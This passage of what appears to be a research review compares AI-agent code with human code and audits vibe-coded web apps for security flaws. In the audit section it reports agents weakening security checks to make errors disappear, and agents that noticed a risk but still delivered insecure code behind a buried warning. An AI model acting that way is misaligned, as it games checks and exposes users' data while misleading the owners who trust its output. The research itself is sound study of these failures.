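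Without a comparison group, it's hard to say whether 22.7% is a lot. Liu and colleagues left out human commits on purpose because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, which could make the baseline unreliable and misleading. Earlier research they cite found that smells in human-written code also last a long time.

### Agents' pull requests against people's

Kraishan compared 33,596 pull requests opened by agents with 4,027 opened by people, all between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars. The security analysis covered only the 8,933 requests with Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. It looked for eight risky patterns, which Kraishan calls security smells, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Most of the gap came from the agents' requests having fewer passwords and access keys typed into the code (0.9% against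 2.2%) and fewer commands that execute text as code.

Reverts varied more by agent. Within 90 days, teams reverted 6.1% of merged Codex requests, 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of human ones. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate.

Two features of the method make the revert rates less solid than they look:

- Kraishan looked for revert messages only on later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most. As described, this would also count a revert of somebody else's change to the same file, so a request that touches a busy file could look worse than it was.
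- The human requests come from just 810 repositories, where agents opened 9,750 requests. But the revert rate for Codex rests on 17,756 requests, so many of them must come from other repositories. If teams in those other projects revert less in general, Codex gets the credit.

A stricter search suggests the opposite. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) started from the same collection but kept only projects with at least 500 stars. They looked for later pull requests that fixed something in the same file within 30 days. Two people judged whether each pull request in a sample corrected the original change, and a model judged the rest. About 90% of the model's fix labels were correct.

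Over the same period, 3.7% of the agents' merged requests needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same repositories, the agents' odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times the human odds, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. The search may miss more human mistakes than agent ones, because a developer who pushes a correction straight to the main branch never opens a second pull request. This comparison is still probably better evidence than the revert rates, because it checks directly whether a change was wrong and holds the project constant. Kraishan's human revert rate is also nearly five times the share of human requests with a verified fix. The 90-day window explains some of that gap, but developers usually undo a change only as a last resort, so the revert search has probably caught unrelated reverts too.

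Other measures show little difference between agents and people. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, sampled 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by humans from Python projects, up to November 2025. They found bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "crash", then traced the corrected lines back to the change that introduced them. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In every part, a slightly smaller share of agent pull requests than human ones introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was still tiny.

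*Will It Survive?* (2026) measured how long code lasts before somebody changes it, using 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories. With every pull request weighted equally, developers changed lines written by AI agents later than lines written by humans, at about 83% of the human rate at any given moment. That contradicts the idea that agent code is disposable. But code can also last because nobody understands it well enough to change it, so this is weak evidence of quality.

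The result also depends on whether the count includes vendored code, meaning outside libraries copied into the project. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that about 34% of the human lines were vendored, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Including vendored code raised the share of human lines that were later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, which would make agent code look much more durable than human code.

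### Differences between vendors

The table combines three of these studies. The first two columns come from Kraishan, the third from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, and the last from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who adjusted the agents' merge rates for differences between projects.

| Who opened the request | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days | Needed a verified fix within 30 days | Merged |
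|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% | 5.5% | 73.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% | 3.5% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% | 5.2% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% | 3.7% | 43.0% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% | 3.2% | 84.3% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% | 2.3% | about 85%, unadjusted |

The tools differ widely, but the data don't support ranking them. Codex had the lowest revert rate and the highest rate of verified fixes, possibly because its users prefer to repair a faulty change with another pull request instead of undoing it. Devin had the highest revert rate, yet in Liu and colleagues' data it introduced the fewest issues per commit, 0.89 against 1.95 for Claude. The verified-fix rates for Claude Code and Cursor are based on only 63 and 153 pull requests, so neither is very reliable.

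Security smells appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, about twice the human rate. But its median request was roughly eight times as long as a Codex or Devin request, and a longer change has more room for at least one risky pattern. Counted per line, its smell rate is only very slightly above the human level. A large share of its requests were merged, but that doesn't settle whether its code is worse, because people may use it for different work and stay more involved.

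Kraishan concludes that studies should stop treating "AI-generated code" as one category. That seems right, though a vendor's name covers several things, including the model, the interface, the typical user and the typical task. These data don't show that a team would revert fewer changes by switching from Devin to Codex for the same work.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing totals with rates. In an invented example, a project has 10,000 lines and 100 warnings, or 10 per thousand lines. Agents then add 4,000 lines with 32 warnings, or 8 per thousand. A study of pull requests would find that the agents write better code than people, while a study of the whole project would find 32% more warnings, and both would be correct.

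Some evidence suggests that the density of code smells has fallen while their total number has risen. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) compares Java and Python projects across three periods, from before language models to the age of agents. The median density of code smells fell by about 17% in Java and 34% in Python. Many other things changed over those years, so AI may not be the cause. Wordy code also lowers density without removing any smells, and agents often wrote wordy code in the controlled tests. The total is usually the better measure for someone who has to maintain the program.

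Some damage also doesn't show in any single change. If an agent adds one more branch to the same function in each of eight pull requests, each change is small and reasonable, but the function becomes very complicated. Kraishan's measures are based on the lines that each pull request adds, so they would mostly miss this, while SonarQube's score for the whole project would reflect it.

The studies also count different faults, such as passwords left in the code and tangled functions. These mistakes are unrelated, so the data are consistent with agents leaking fewer passwords than people while also leaving projects harder to follow.

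The choice of tasks probably favours agents in the pull-request studies. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, agents had their requests merged most reliably when the job was narrow and easy to check, such as updating documentation or build settings. They did worse on work that required a wider understanding of the project. Reverts and follow-up fixes can also be measured only for merged requests, which excludes more than half of Devin's. Whole-project studies avoid these problems because they count everything, but teams choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as the project is about to grow.

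Code review may also explain why the results differ. Kraishan's projects all have more than 100 stars, and popular projects are more likely to have maintainers who reject bad changes. The median project in the Cursor study had three contributors, so there may have been nobody to do that. But human review is limited even in repositories where people and agents both work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that about 71% of agents' pull requests in such repositories received a recorded review, and that agents alone wrote the reviews in 58% of those cases, so only about 30% of the requests had a recorded human review. The share that a person read is higher, since maintainers can read a change without commenting, but a project's popularity doesn't guarantee that a person read the code.

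The last difference is how long the studies tracked projects. Half of the verified fixes within 30 days came in the first week, so a short window seems good enough for catching plain mistakes, but it is much worse for catching design problems. Complexity in Agarwal and colleagues' projects was still rising five months after adoption, and the extra work it causes would come even later, when somebody tries to change the program. Kraishan's 90-day window is too short to capture that work, and six months may also be too short.

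Both sets of results most likely mean that the agent changes a team accepts are, on average, about as sound as changes made by people, and perhaps a little more likely to need a fix. Projects that accept many such changes end up with more code, more warnings and more complexity. How much harm that does depends on whether people will have to read the code or agents will maintain it, and none of these studies followed projects long enough to measure it.

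### Projects that give agents written instructions

Average effects could hide differences between careful and careless teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested one visible sign of care, whether a project has committed instructions for its AI tools. These range from a page of rules, such as "never use magic numbers", to definitions of several specialised agents that hand work to each other. Of the 509 projects in Agarwal and colleagues' data that the researchers could still trace, 273 had such files.

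They made their main comparison among projects that hadn't used an AI editor before:

| Average change after agents arrived | No committed instructions | Committed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Projects with instructions added more lines of code than projects without them, and their complexity rose about half as much. A few pages of rules take an afternoon to write. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues recommend writing them, but they call their result hypothesis-generating, and there are good reasons not to claim more than that.

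The biggest weakness of this comparison is timing. Only 3.8% of the projects with instructions had committed them before the month they began using agents. The rest wrote them in that month or later, so in most projects the instructions can't have shaped everything the agents did. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that teams may have written instructions in response to bad code, which would make the true benefit larger than it looks. The benefit could also be smaller than it looks, because teams whose agents work well have more reason to keep using them and to invest in setting them up.

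The projects differ in other ways. Those with instructions had a median of 174 stars and 389 pull requests, against 55 and 87 for those without. They may also review more strictly, test more or pay for better models. Warnings in the projects without instructions were already elevated before they adopted agents, so the comparison of warnings is weaker than the comparison of complexity.

The gap between the two groups' rises in complexity could be due to chance, even though each rise is statistically significant. On the study's logarithmic scale, the rises are 0.42 and 0.24, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.08. The difference is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.14 if the two estimates are independent, and a difference of that size often arises by chance. This calculation is only rough because both groups share the same comparison projects.

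In the controlled tests, telling models to avoid sloppy code made their code much less eroded, so similar instructions probably have some effect in real projects. But the researchers recorded only whether an instruction file existed, so a carefully written guide counted the same as an empty template. In a separate set of company repositories, developers had never edited 73.8% of such files after first committing them. More elaborate setups aren't clearly better. The 40 projects with workflows for several agents showed no significant rise in complexity, but their share of duplicated lines rose by 31.4%. A trial that assigned instruction files at random, before projects adopted any agent, would show much more clearly whether the files have an effect.

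### How recent the evidence is

Most of these results describe the tools of 2024 and 2025. None of the studies above that compare the quality of agents' changes with people's includes a change made in 2026. The latest of these, by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025. The data in the Cursor and autonomous-agent studies end in August and November 2025, and He and colleagues don't know which models their projects used.

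Liu and colleagues have newer data that run to March 2026. Nearly half of their commits were less than three months old when measured, which dates those commits to roughly the winter of 2025–26. The newer commits don't look cleaner. Dividing tracked issues by commits gives 1.2 issues per commit for commits more than nine months old, 1.6 for six to nine months, 1.4 for three to six months, and 1.6 for the newest.

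This doesn't show that models have failed to improve. Claude introduces more issues per commit than the other tools, so the average could rise if its share of commits grew, even if every model got better. Commits may also have become longer as agents took on bigger jobs, and Liu and colleagues group all versions of each tool together.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found a small sign of progress during 2025. The share of agents' pull requests that introduced a bug fell as projects gained experience with agents, most clearly between the second and third quarters of each project's period of agent use. Better models or more experienced reviewers could explain the drop.

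## Audits of finished vibe-coded applications

In most of the projects discussed so far, somebody could have reviewed the generated code before merging it. The audits below examine software that researchers or its makers classed as vibe-coded, much of which probably went online unreviewed. Auditors found security flaws in nearly all the applications they examined closely. Very few also examined human-written software in the same way, so it's hard to say how many of the flaws come from vibe coding.

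### How the VibeApps audit worked

Of the 8,695 web applications in VibeApps, where agents wrote at least 90% of the code, 984 had a working public address. Deng and colleagues drew 200 of these at random and audited them in four steps:

1. Two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Copilot (running GPT-5.3-Codex), read every application's source code twice each, with a different set of security instructions each time. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws.
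2. The team merged reports of the same flaw and kept only flaws that AI had introduced, which left 2,125.
3. Another agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the weak spot and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. This left 1,287.
4. Two of the researchers independently checked each remaining flaw in the code and on the live site, and counted it only if both considered it exploitable. This left 1,186.

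If the team had stopped after the second step, it would have reported 79% more flaws. Unchecked counts can be off by much more. A researcher at Invicti, which sells security-testing software, ran several static-analysis tools on a large set of generated web applications and concluded that the most common findings were mostly false positives.

The audit seems to have missed little. Two outside researchers examined 20 of the applications without seeing the reports and found no additional flaws, although a sample that small can only show that the miss rate is below about 15%. The same method found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, an application made deliberately insecure so that people can practise attacks. Some of those flaws may have been in the models' training data, but others became public only after the models were trained.

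### What it found

Of the 200 applications, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the median vulnerable application had six. The two reviewers rated the flaws using the rules of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web applications. They graded 18.47% of the flaws critical and 47.30% high, the top two grades.

Three kinds of flaw made up 60% of the total:

- Broken access control affected 64.0% of the applications. The program doesn't check whether a user is allowed to see or change something. One site for healthcare providers exposed a large amount of customer information this way.
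- Injection affected 54.0%. The program treats text from a visitor as part of a command or a web page, so the visitor can make it do things.
- Authentication failures affected 51.5%. The program doesn't properly check who the user is.

Larger applications had more flaws in total, but smaller ones had more per line. Applications with up to 5,000 lines averaged 0.85 flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.22 for those above 20,000. The 0.85 figure is rough because only 15 of the 200 applications had 5,000 lines or fewer.

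### Eight failure modes and three root causes

Two of the researchers read the code, commit history and comments to work out how each flaw arose. They grouped the flaws into eight failure modes and traced these to three kinds of defect. Memory defects occur when the agent loses track of a security requirement. Objective defects occur when it puts a working program ahead of a safe one. Knowledge defects occur when the agent or the user doesn't recognise what security requires.

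| Defect | Failure mode | What happens | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the program but not others that need it | 110 (9.3%) |
| Memory | Forgotten obligations | A temporary gap stays open after release | 50 (4.2%) |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The design includes a shortcut that is only good enough for a demonstration | 174 (14.7%) |
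| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent makes an error go away by weakening a security check | 100 (8.4%) |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The user asks for something unsafe and gets it | 9 (0.8%) |
| Knowledge | Hallucination | Security code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 (1.1%) |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code breaks a rule that the request never mentioned | 658 (55.5%) |
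| Knowledge | User-dependent security | Safety depends on a step that the user doesn't know to take | 72 (6.1%) |

One login page in the audit looks up the user by email address and logs them in without checking a password. According to a comment in the code, the check was to be added once the users table had a password field, but nobody added it, and the site went live. The owner could have found the problem by typing a wrong password or reading the comment.

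Most of the other flaws are harder to notice from a browser. In another application, the agent wrote a key check for a new group of web addresses but left 11 older addresses open. Every page still worked for legitimate users, so the owner had no reason to suspect a problem.

The two researchers agreed closely on the labels (0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the labels are guesses about causes. A missing check looks the same whether the agent forgot the requirement or never thought of it. Some flaws were probably assigned to hidden security rules by default, because a missing protection leaves no comment to explain it. Deng and colleagues say they also undercounted insecure instructions, because they could see only those the repository preserved.

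*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for the idea that agents overlook unstated requirements. It compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B on tasks where both wrote working code. Qwen, whose code was less secure, was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the security need behind the request. The researchers then trained Qwen on a mixture of tasks that included planning for security and writing security tests. On BaxBench, a benchmark of web back ends, this raised the share of solutions that both worked and resisted attack by 6.9 percentage points, so agents can learn to look for these requirements. Training Qwen only on examples of secure code made its programs work more often but didn't reliably make them safer.

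INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an official vulnerability record published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes sites built with Lovable whose databases anyone could read or write without logging in, because they lacked adequate rules about which rows each user may see. According to the developer guide Rapidevelopers, the researcher Matt Palmer scanned 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase and found 170 affected. Lovable disputes the record, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That is a reasonable position when the customer is a professional developer, but not when the customer has never heard of row-level rules.

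Vibe-coded applications can also leak data because of a tool's default settings, even if their code has no flaws. The security firm RedAccess found 380,000 publicly accessible pages, applications and other assets built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, as reported in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, held sensitive corporate data. On some of the tools, everything stayed public unless the user switched it to private.

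### What better prompts, tools and models changed

Deng and colleagues then tested whether agents would make the same mistakes under other conditions. They chose 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs, and checked by hand whether the flaw came back.

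| Condition | Flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Baseline: GPT-5.6 Terra, short non-expert prompt | 25.7% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |
| Agent given a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
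| Detailed prompt with technical instructions | 45.7% |

Each condition had 210 runs, so differences of two or three percentage points could easily be chance, but the larger ones probably aren't. Adding a few words to ask for production-ready code more than halved the rate, which suggests that the agent often could have written the safe version but didn't when the request was short. The stronger model was no better than the middle one.

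The detailed prompt nearly doubled the rate. Deng and colleagues think the technical instructions made the agent follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgment about security. If so, a user with some technical knowledge who specifies everything except security could get worse results than a complete beginner.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent had recognised the risk. It often wrote a warning or a comment but still delivered the insecure code. A programmer who reads the output could act on such a warning, but a vibe coder in the strict sense won't see a comment in the code and may skip a warning in the agent's message.

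The baseline rate doesn't show that newer models avoid three quarters of the old mistakes, because the team picked cases where an agent had already gone wrong, and agents are inconsistent. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, three runs of the same setup didn't all have the same outcome. The agents that wrote the original flaws would therefore have avoided some of them on a second try. The team also checked only for the original flaw, so a run that avoided it could have introduced another.

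### No human-written comparison group

Deng and colleagues audited no human-written applications, but they print OWASP's figures next to their own. Broken access control affects 3.74% of applications in OWASP's data and 64.0% in theirs. They warn that the figures are for reference only, because the two datasets differ in scope and in how testers looked for flaws.

The method can greatly affect how many vulnerabilities an audit finds. Escape.tech's *Methodology* describes the security vendor's scan of over 5,600 public vibe-coded applications, which found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly 0.4 per application. The VibeApps audit found 5.9 per application. The applications may differ too, but most of the gap presumably comes from how thoroughly each team looked. Dividing the VibeApps figure by OWASP's would likewise combine differences in method with any real difference between people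 and models.

Older studies suggest that code written by human programmers, the baseline for comparison, is often insecure. In *Understanding security mistakes developers make*, Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) analysed 94 entries to a secure-programming contest, whose participants knew that security counted. They found that misunderstanding security concepts caused vulnerabilities in 78% of the projects, and simple mistakes caused them in 21%.

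Studies of password storage are an even closer comparison to the hidden security rules. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) cites earlier laboratory studies in which no computer science student stored passwords securely without an explicit request. Students commonly explained that they would have done so for a company. The researchers then hired freelance developers for a similar task. Sophos News (2019) reports that only 15 of 43 used salting, which adds random data to each password to make it harder to crack.

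The rates in these studies can't be compared with the 91.0%, because the tasks and checks were different. The studies do show that people have long had a habit of leaving out security nobody asked for. The 91.0% is therefore a good reason to be careful about entering personal data into a vibe-coded site, but it is very weak evidence that the site's builders would have made a safer one by hand.

A proper comparison would put small human-written web applications through the same four steps. The automated audits of all 200 applications took 128 hours of computing, so the main expense would be the expert review. Finding suitable applications would be harder. Sites from before 2022 are free of agent-written code, but those still online are the ones that somebody has maintained, and their outdated libraries may contain flaws that were unknown when the sites were new. Recent sites avoid both problems,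 but a researcher can't easily confirm that a person wrote them.

### New security findings in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues compared commits within their own data, which consists of sessions that developers recorded between January and September 2026. They ran Semgrep, a static-analysis tool, on each repository before and after every commit and counted the new security findings. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that a person and an agent wrote together and 0.12 for human-only commits.

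The finding that vibe coding is nearly four times as risky per line as writing code by hand is hard to accept at face value, because the low human rate may partly reflect very large commits. If the overall rate of 0.13 is the average over all added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied only about 3% of the lines, or at most 6% allowing for rounding, even though they come from 41.1% of the sessions. The other commits must then be far larger. Very large commits often contain copied libraries, data or generated files, in which a scanner finds little to report.

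One rule produced 33% of all findings. It flags project automation scripts that refer to an outside component by a label, because the component's owner could later attach that label to different code. This is a real risk but not a flaw in the application itself. By the same arithmetic, vibe-coded commits produced only about a tenth of all findings. The published breakdown combines the three modes, so the rule could account for all of the vibe-coded findings or none of them.

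The sample covers only early adopters who chose to record themselves, and its vibe-coding category doesn't show whether anybody read the code. An agent also helped in the human-only sessions, so 0.12 isn't a rate for programming without AI.

In reviewed pull requests, by contrast, risky code was less common in agents' changes than in people's. Data on leaked passwords and access keys match SWE-chat's findings instead. The security firm GitGuardian found such secrets in 3.2% of AI-assisted commits, against a baseline of 1.5%, according to the Malta Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Review could explain the difference, because a reviewer who sees a password in a pull request will probably block it, and many commits are never reviewed. Nobody has tested this directly, and the baseline presumably includes AI-assisted commits that were not labeled as such.

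### Tests and duplicated code

In November 2026, Hora and colleagues examined whether vibe-coded projects have any tests by comparing their 335 self-labelled projects with four groups of the same size. The control group consisted of randomly chosen repositories with a similar mix of languages, numbers of commits, creation dates and stars.

| Group | Have tests | Median test files, where there are any | Have automated checks or builds |
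|---|---|---|---|
| Self-labelled vibe-coded | 52.8% | 13 | 43.6% |
| Control | 57.0% | 15 | 52.5% |
| Popular, similar creation dates | 88.4% | 234.5 | 87.2% |
| Popular, any creation date | 91.6% | 255 | 89.9% |
| Most popular on GitHub | 94.6% | 327 | 91.9% |

The headline comparison, about half against about 90%, mostly reflects how common tests are in popular projects. The gap with the control group is 4.2 percentage points, and chance would produce one at least that large about 31% of the time. This doesn't prove that the groups are equal, because by a rough calculation the data are compatible with anything from a 12-point lead for the controls to a 3-point lead for the vibe-coded projects.

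The difference is somewhat clearer in the last column, which counts projects with a configuration file for a service that runs tests or builds the software automatically, usually whenever somebody changes the code. A gap of nearly nine points would arise by chance only about one time in fifty, though Hora and colleagues don't report a significance test for it. Vibe coders may have an agent write tests about as often as other developers' projects include them, but be less likely to set up a service that keeps running them.

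Newer projects are much more likely to have tests. The share rose from 18.2% of projects created in February and March 2025 to 72.2% of those created in October and November 2026. Each two-month period averages only about 30 projects, so the endpoints are noisy, but the half-year figures also rose steadily, from 31.0% to 65.2%. Older projects have had longer to add tests, so the real change in habits is, if anything, larger. Hora and colleagues suggest that agents increasingly write tests to check their own work, which fits the finding that 48.6% of the projects with tests had them from the first commit. They don't report how the share changed over time in the control group, where it may have changed just as much.

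These rates don't measure test quality, and they vary widely between languages. Only 40% of the TypeScript and JavaScript projects had tests, compared with 61.7% of the Python projects. Web applications like those in VibeApps mostly use TypeScript or JavaScript, so they may well be less likely to have tests than the overall rate suggests.

The control group probably contains a lot of generated code too. The controls are matched on creation date, so they all date from the vibe-coding era, and the selection doesn't exclude vibe-coded projects whose makers didn't label them. Roughly three quarters of the new projects that Robbes and colleagues studied use coding agents, but those projects have at least 100 commits, while the median self-labelled one has 35, so the share among the controls could be quite different.

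The study compares projects labelled as vibe-coded with similar projects that lack the label. If some of these controls were also vibe-coded, the effect on the result depends on how agents influence testing. If half of them were vibe-coded and had tests as often as the labelled projects, the other half would need a rate of 61.2% to bring the average to 57.0%, and the true gap would be 8 points instead of 4. If three quarters were vibe-coded, the gap would be 17 points. But agents often write tests without being asked, so the controls may have more tests than they would if people had written them by hand. In that case, a comparison with purely human work would look better for vibe coding.

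The only evidence on duplicated code is a small comparison between tools. *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026) examined nine applications, three each from Lovable, Replit and v0. About 60% of the lines in Replit's applications were duplicates, compared with at most 7% in v0's and none in Lovable's. But Lovable's applications had the longest estimated repair time, at 3,771 minutes against 1,688 for Replit and 941 for v0. More than half of Lovable's total came from one rule about outdated functions, and one unusual application raised the average. Nine applications are too few to rank the tools, but vibe-coded software evidently doesn't always contain duplicated code.

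### Which flaws come from not reading the code

Most of the security flaws look like those that inexperienced developers generally introduce. More than half of the VibeApps flaws break a rule that nobody mentioned, as the students did with their passwords. An amateur who wrote or read every line would probably have left these flaws in, because they wouldn't have known the rule either. The shortage of tests also seems typical of small projects, though the contaminated controls limit that comparison.

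Other flaws depend much more on nobody reading the code. A developer who types a reminder to add a password check knows that the check is missing, but an owner who never opens the file won't see a reminder written by an agent. Nor will the owner see a comment describing the encryption as good enough for a demo, or notice that the agent weakened a check to get rid of an error. Forgotten obligations, demo-oriented design, function-fix side effects and hallucination account for 337 of the 1,186 flaws, or 28%. That is probably an upper estimate of the share that depends on unread code, since people also ship their own demo code and forget their own reminders. Calls to security functions that don't exist are the most distinctive flaw of generated code, but they are rare.

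Vibe coding may do more harm by increasing the number of applications than by increasing the number of flaws in each. Somebody who could never have built a customer database can now put one online in about a week. Deng and colleagues note that Lovable reported more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. Even if these are at least as secure as applications that amateurs built by hand, there are probably far more of them, and many hold other people's data.

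## Whether generated software can be recognised by its look

Many designers believe they can tell how a product was built by looking at its pages. Kosta Canatselis, who designs user interfaces, writes that he can spot "AI slop" in about three seconds, from signs such as a purple-to-blue gradient or a coloured line down the left edge of a panel. He finds these products competent but says they don't come from anywhere.

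People who say they can recognise generated software by its look may well be right about the pages they spot. But they have no reason to suspect a generated page that doesn't look generated, so they never learn how many they miss.

### The Show HN check

Adrian Krebs, in *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns*, tried to turn this feeling into a count. Show HN is the part of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where people present things they have made. Krebs asked designers he knew which patterns they associate with AI and sorted the answers into four groups:

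- **Fonts:** the typeface Inter used for everything, especially a large centred headline, or a single word in serif italics
- **Colours:** a shade he calls "VibeCode Purple", permanent dark mode with grey text, gradients, and coloured glows
- **Layout:** a small badge above the main headline, identical feature cards with an icon on top, a coloured stripe along one edge of a card, numbered steps, and rows of statistics
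- **Styling code:** shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made components, and panels that imitate frosted glass

An automated browser loads each site's landing page, and a script checks its structure and styles for 16 patterns. Each check follows a fixed rule, so the same page always gets the same score. Krebs deliberately avoided having a model judge screenshots. As of early December 2026, his latest run covers 1,590 submissions:

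| Tier | Patterns found | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 or more | 347 | 22% |
| Medium | 2 or 3 | 508 | 32% |
| Low | 0 or 1 | 735 | 46% |

Krebs's cut-offs are arbitrary, and the top one has dropped from five patterns to four. AI Productivity's *One in Five Show HN Projects Uses 5+ AI Design Clichés* describes the first run, in which 21% of 500 sites had five or more. The newer percentage is similar but not directly comparable. If the list of patterns stayed the same, the share with five or more has probably fallen, because some of the 347 sites must have exactly four.

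Krebs checked results by hand and puts the false positives at "maybe 5-10%", but it isn't clear what he counts as a false positive. By looking at a page, he can tell whether a badge the script reported is there, but not whether a person or a model put it there. The figure therefore probably describes how well the script finds the patterns. To learn how well the patterns identify generated sites, he would need to run the script on pages of known origin, and his post describes no such test.

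The figure also affects how far to trust each tier, and the high tier is much more reliable than the medium one. If every check wrongly reported its pattern on 5% of the pages that lack it, and these errors were independent, about 19% of the pages with none of the 16 patterns would land in the medium tier or above, but fewer than 1% would reach the high tier. At an error rate of 10%, the shares would be about 49% and 7%.

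The post first appeared on Hacker News under a headline saying that Show HN submissions had tripled and were now mostly vibe-coded. A reader objected that it misused the term, because the post was about how the pages looked. The headline was then changed to say that the submissions mostly had the same vibe-coded look.

The objection is right under the strict definition and mostly right under the broad one. The script would flag a database engine that a programmer wrote by hand if an agent had made only the page announcing it. If somebody had an agent build a whole product, read none of the code and asked for a page in the style of a 1970s cookbook, the script would probably miss it.

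Krebs calls the look uninspired rather than bad. He says that before AI, everything looked like Bootstrap, a free library of ready-made page components. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence for this, a 2021 study which found that websites had grown more alike since 2007. Differences in layout had shrunk by more than 30%, largely because developers adopted shared libraries such as Bootstrap. A shared look can therefore come from any popular default, and a page built by hand from a fashionable template could trigger several of Krebs's checks.

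### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time if generated sites are rare in the group it checks. Take an invented checker that catches 80% of generated sites and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and run it on two groups of 1,000 sites:

| | 40% of sites are generated | 5% of sites are generated |
|---|---|---|
| Generated sites | 400 | 50 |
| Generated sites it flags | 320 | 40 |
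| Other sites | 600 | 950 |
| Other sites it flags | 60 | 95 |
| All flagged sites | 380 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 30% |

Both columns use the same checker, but the second has so many more human-made sites that most of the checker's flags there are mistakes. Someone who learned to spot AI pages on Show HN and then used the same signs to judge the sites of long-established local businesses, for example, would make many false accusations.

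The checker could still be used to estimate how many sites were generated. It flags 13.5% of the sites in the second column, and correcting for its error rates gives the true figure of 5%. Researchers make the same kind of correction with classifiers that recognise model-written code. But nobody can apply it to Krebs's 22% without knowing what share of generated sites his script misses.

Generated pages are probably common on Show HN, since roughly three quarters of new GitHub projects above a modest size use coding agents. If the same share of Show HN pages were generated, 96% of the hypothetical checker's flags would be right, though calling every site generated would already be right 75% of the time. A clean result would be weak evidence that a site wasn't generated, because 40% of unflagged sites would be.

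### Whether generated pages are alike

Models repeat themselves when a request leaves the design open. The best evidence comes from *Design Creativity Bench* (2026), by Rusia, Bhole and colleagues at Kombai, a software company that also runs the benchmark's public leaderboard. They gave 160 design briefs to 15 models from 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The briefs came in pairs with the same goal, such as an account settings page, but for different products. Human designers worked from the same briefs and could adapt designs from public galleries.

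To compare two pages, the team split them into segments, matched the segments and scored how different they were, from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different). They trained the score to ignore changes of wording, icons and spacing, because a product card with a new title is still the same card. To check the score, they labelled 100 pairs of designs by hand as distinct or not. A distinct pair scored higher than a non-distinct one about 85% of the time.

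| Comparison | Models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Same brief, two designs from different makers | 0.592 | 0.764 (a person's design against a model's) |
| Same goal, two different products | 0.581 | 0.902 |
| Share of the brief's requirements met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |

Models met the briefs about as well as people did, but every model's designs varied much less on both measures of variety. A model's pages for two unrelated tasks differed by 0.811 on average, less than human designs for the same goal differed from each other.

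The first row compares human designs with models' designs, so 0.764 shows that people's pages stand apart from the models' cluster, not how much they vary among themselves. In the second row, if different designers made the two pages, part of the 0.902 comes from differences between the designers. These designers were also working on a brief for a study, and small businesses that buy a template would presumably produce more similar pages.

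The results also help explain why people feel that they can recognise particular models. GPT-6 Astra's pages differed most from those of other companies' models (0.646), and it repeated its own designs more than any other model (0.472). This combination gives it a house style that is easy to recognise for anyone who has seen a few of its pages. Across all 15 models, the two rankings were unrelated.

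Imteyaz and colleagues also report that designs converge, but their evidence is weaker. They gave 24 tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, v0 and Bolt and compared screenshots of the 120 interfaces. Between pairs of tools, the average visual difference ranged only from 0.119 to 0.151 and the average layout difference from 0.181 to 0.211, though colours varied more.

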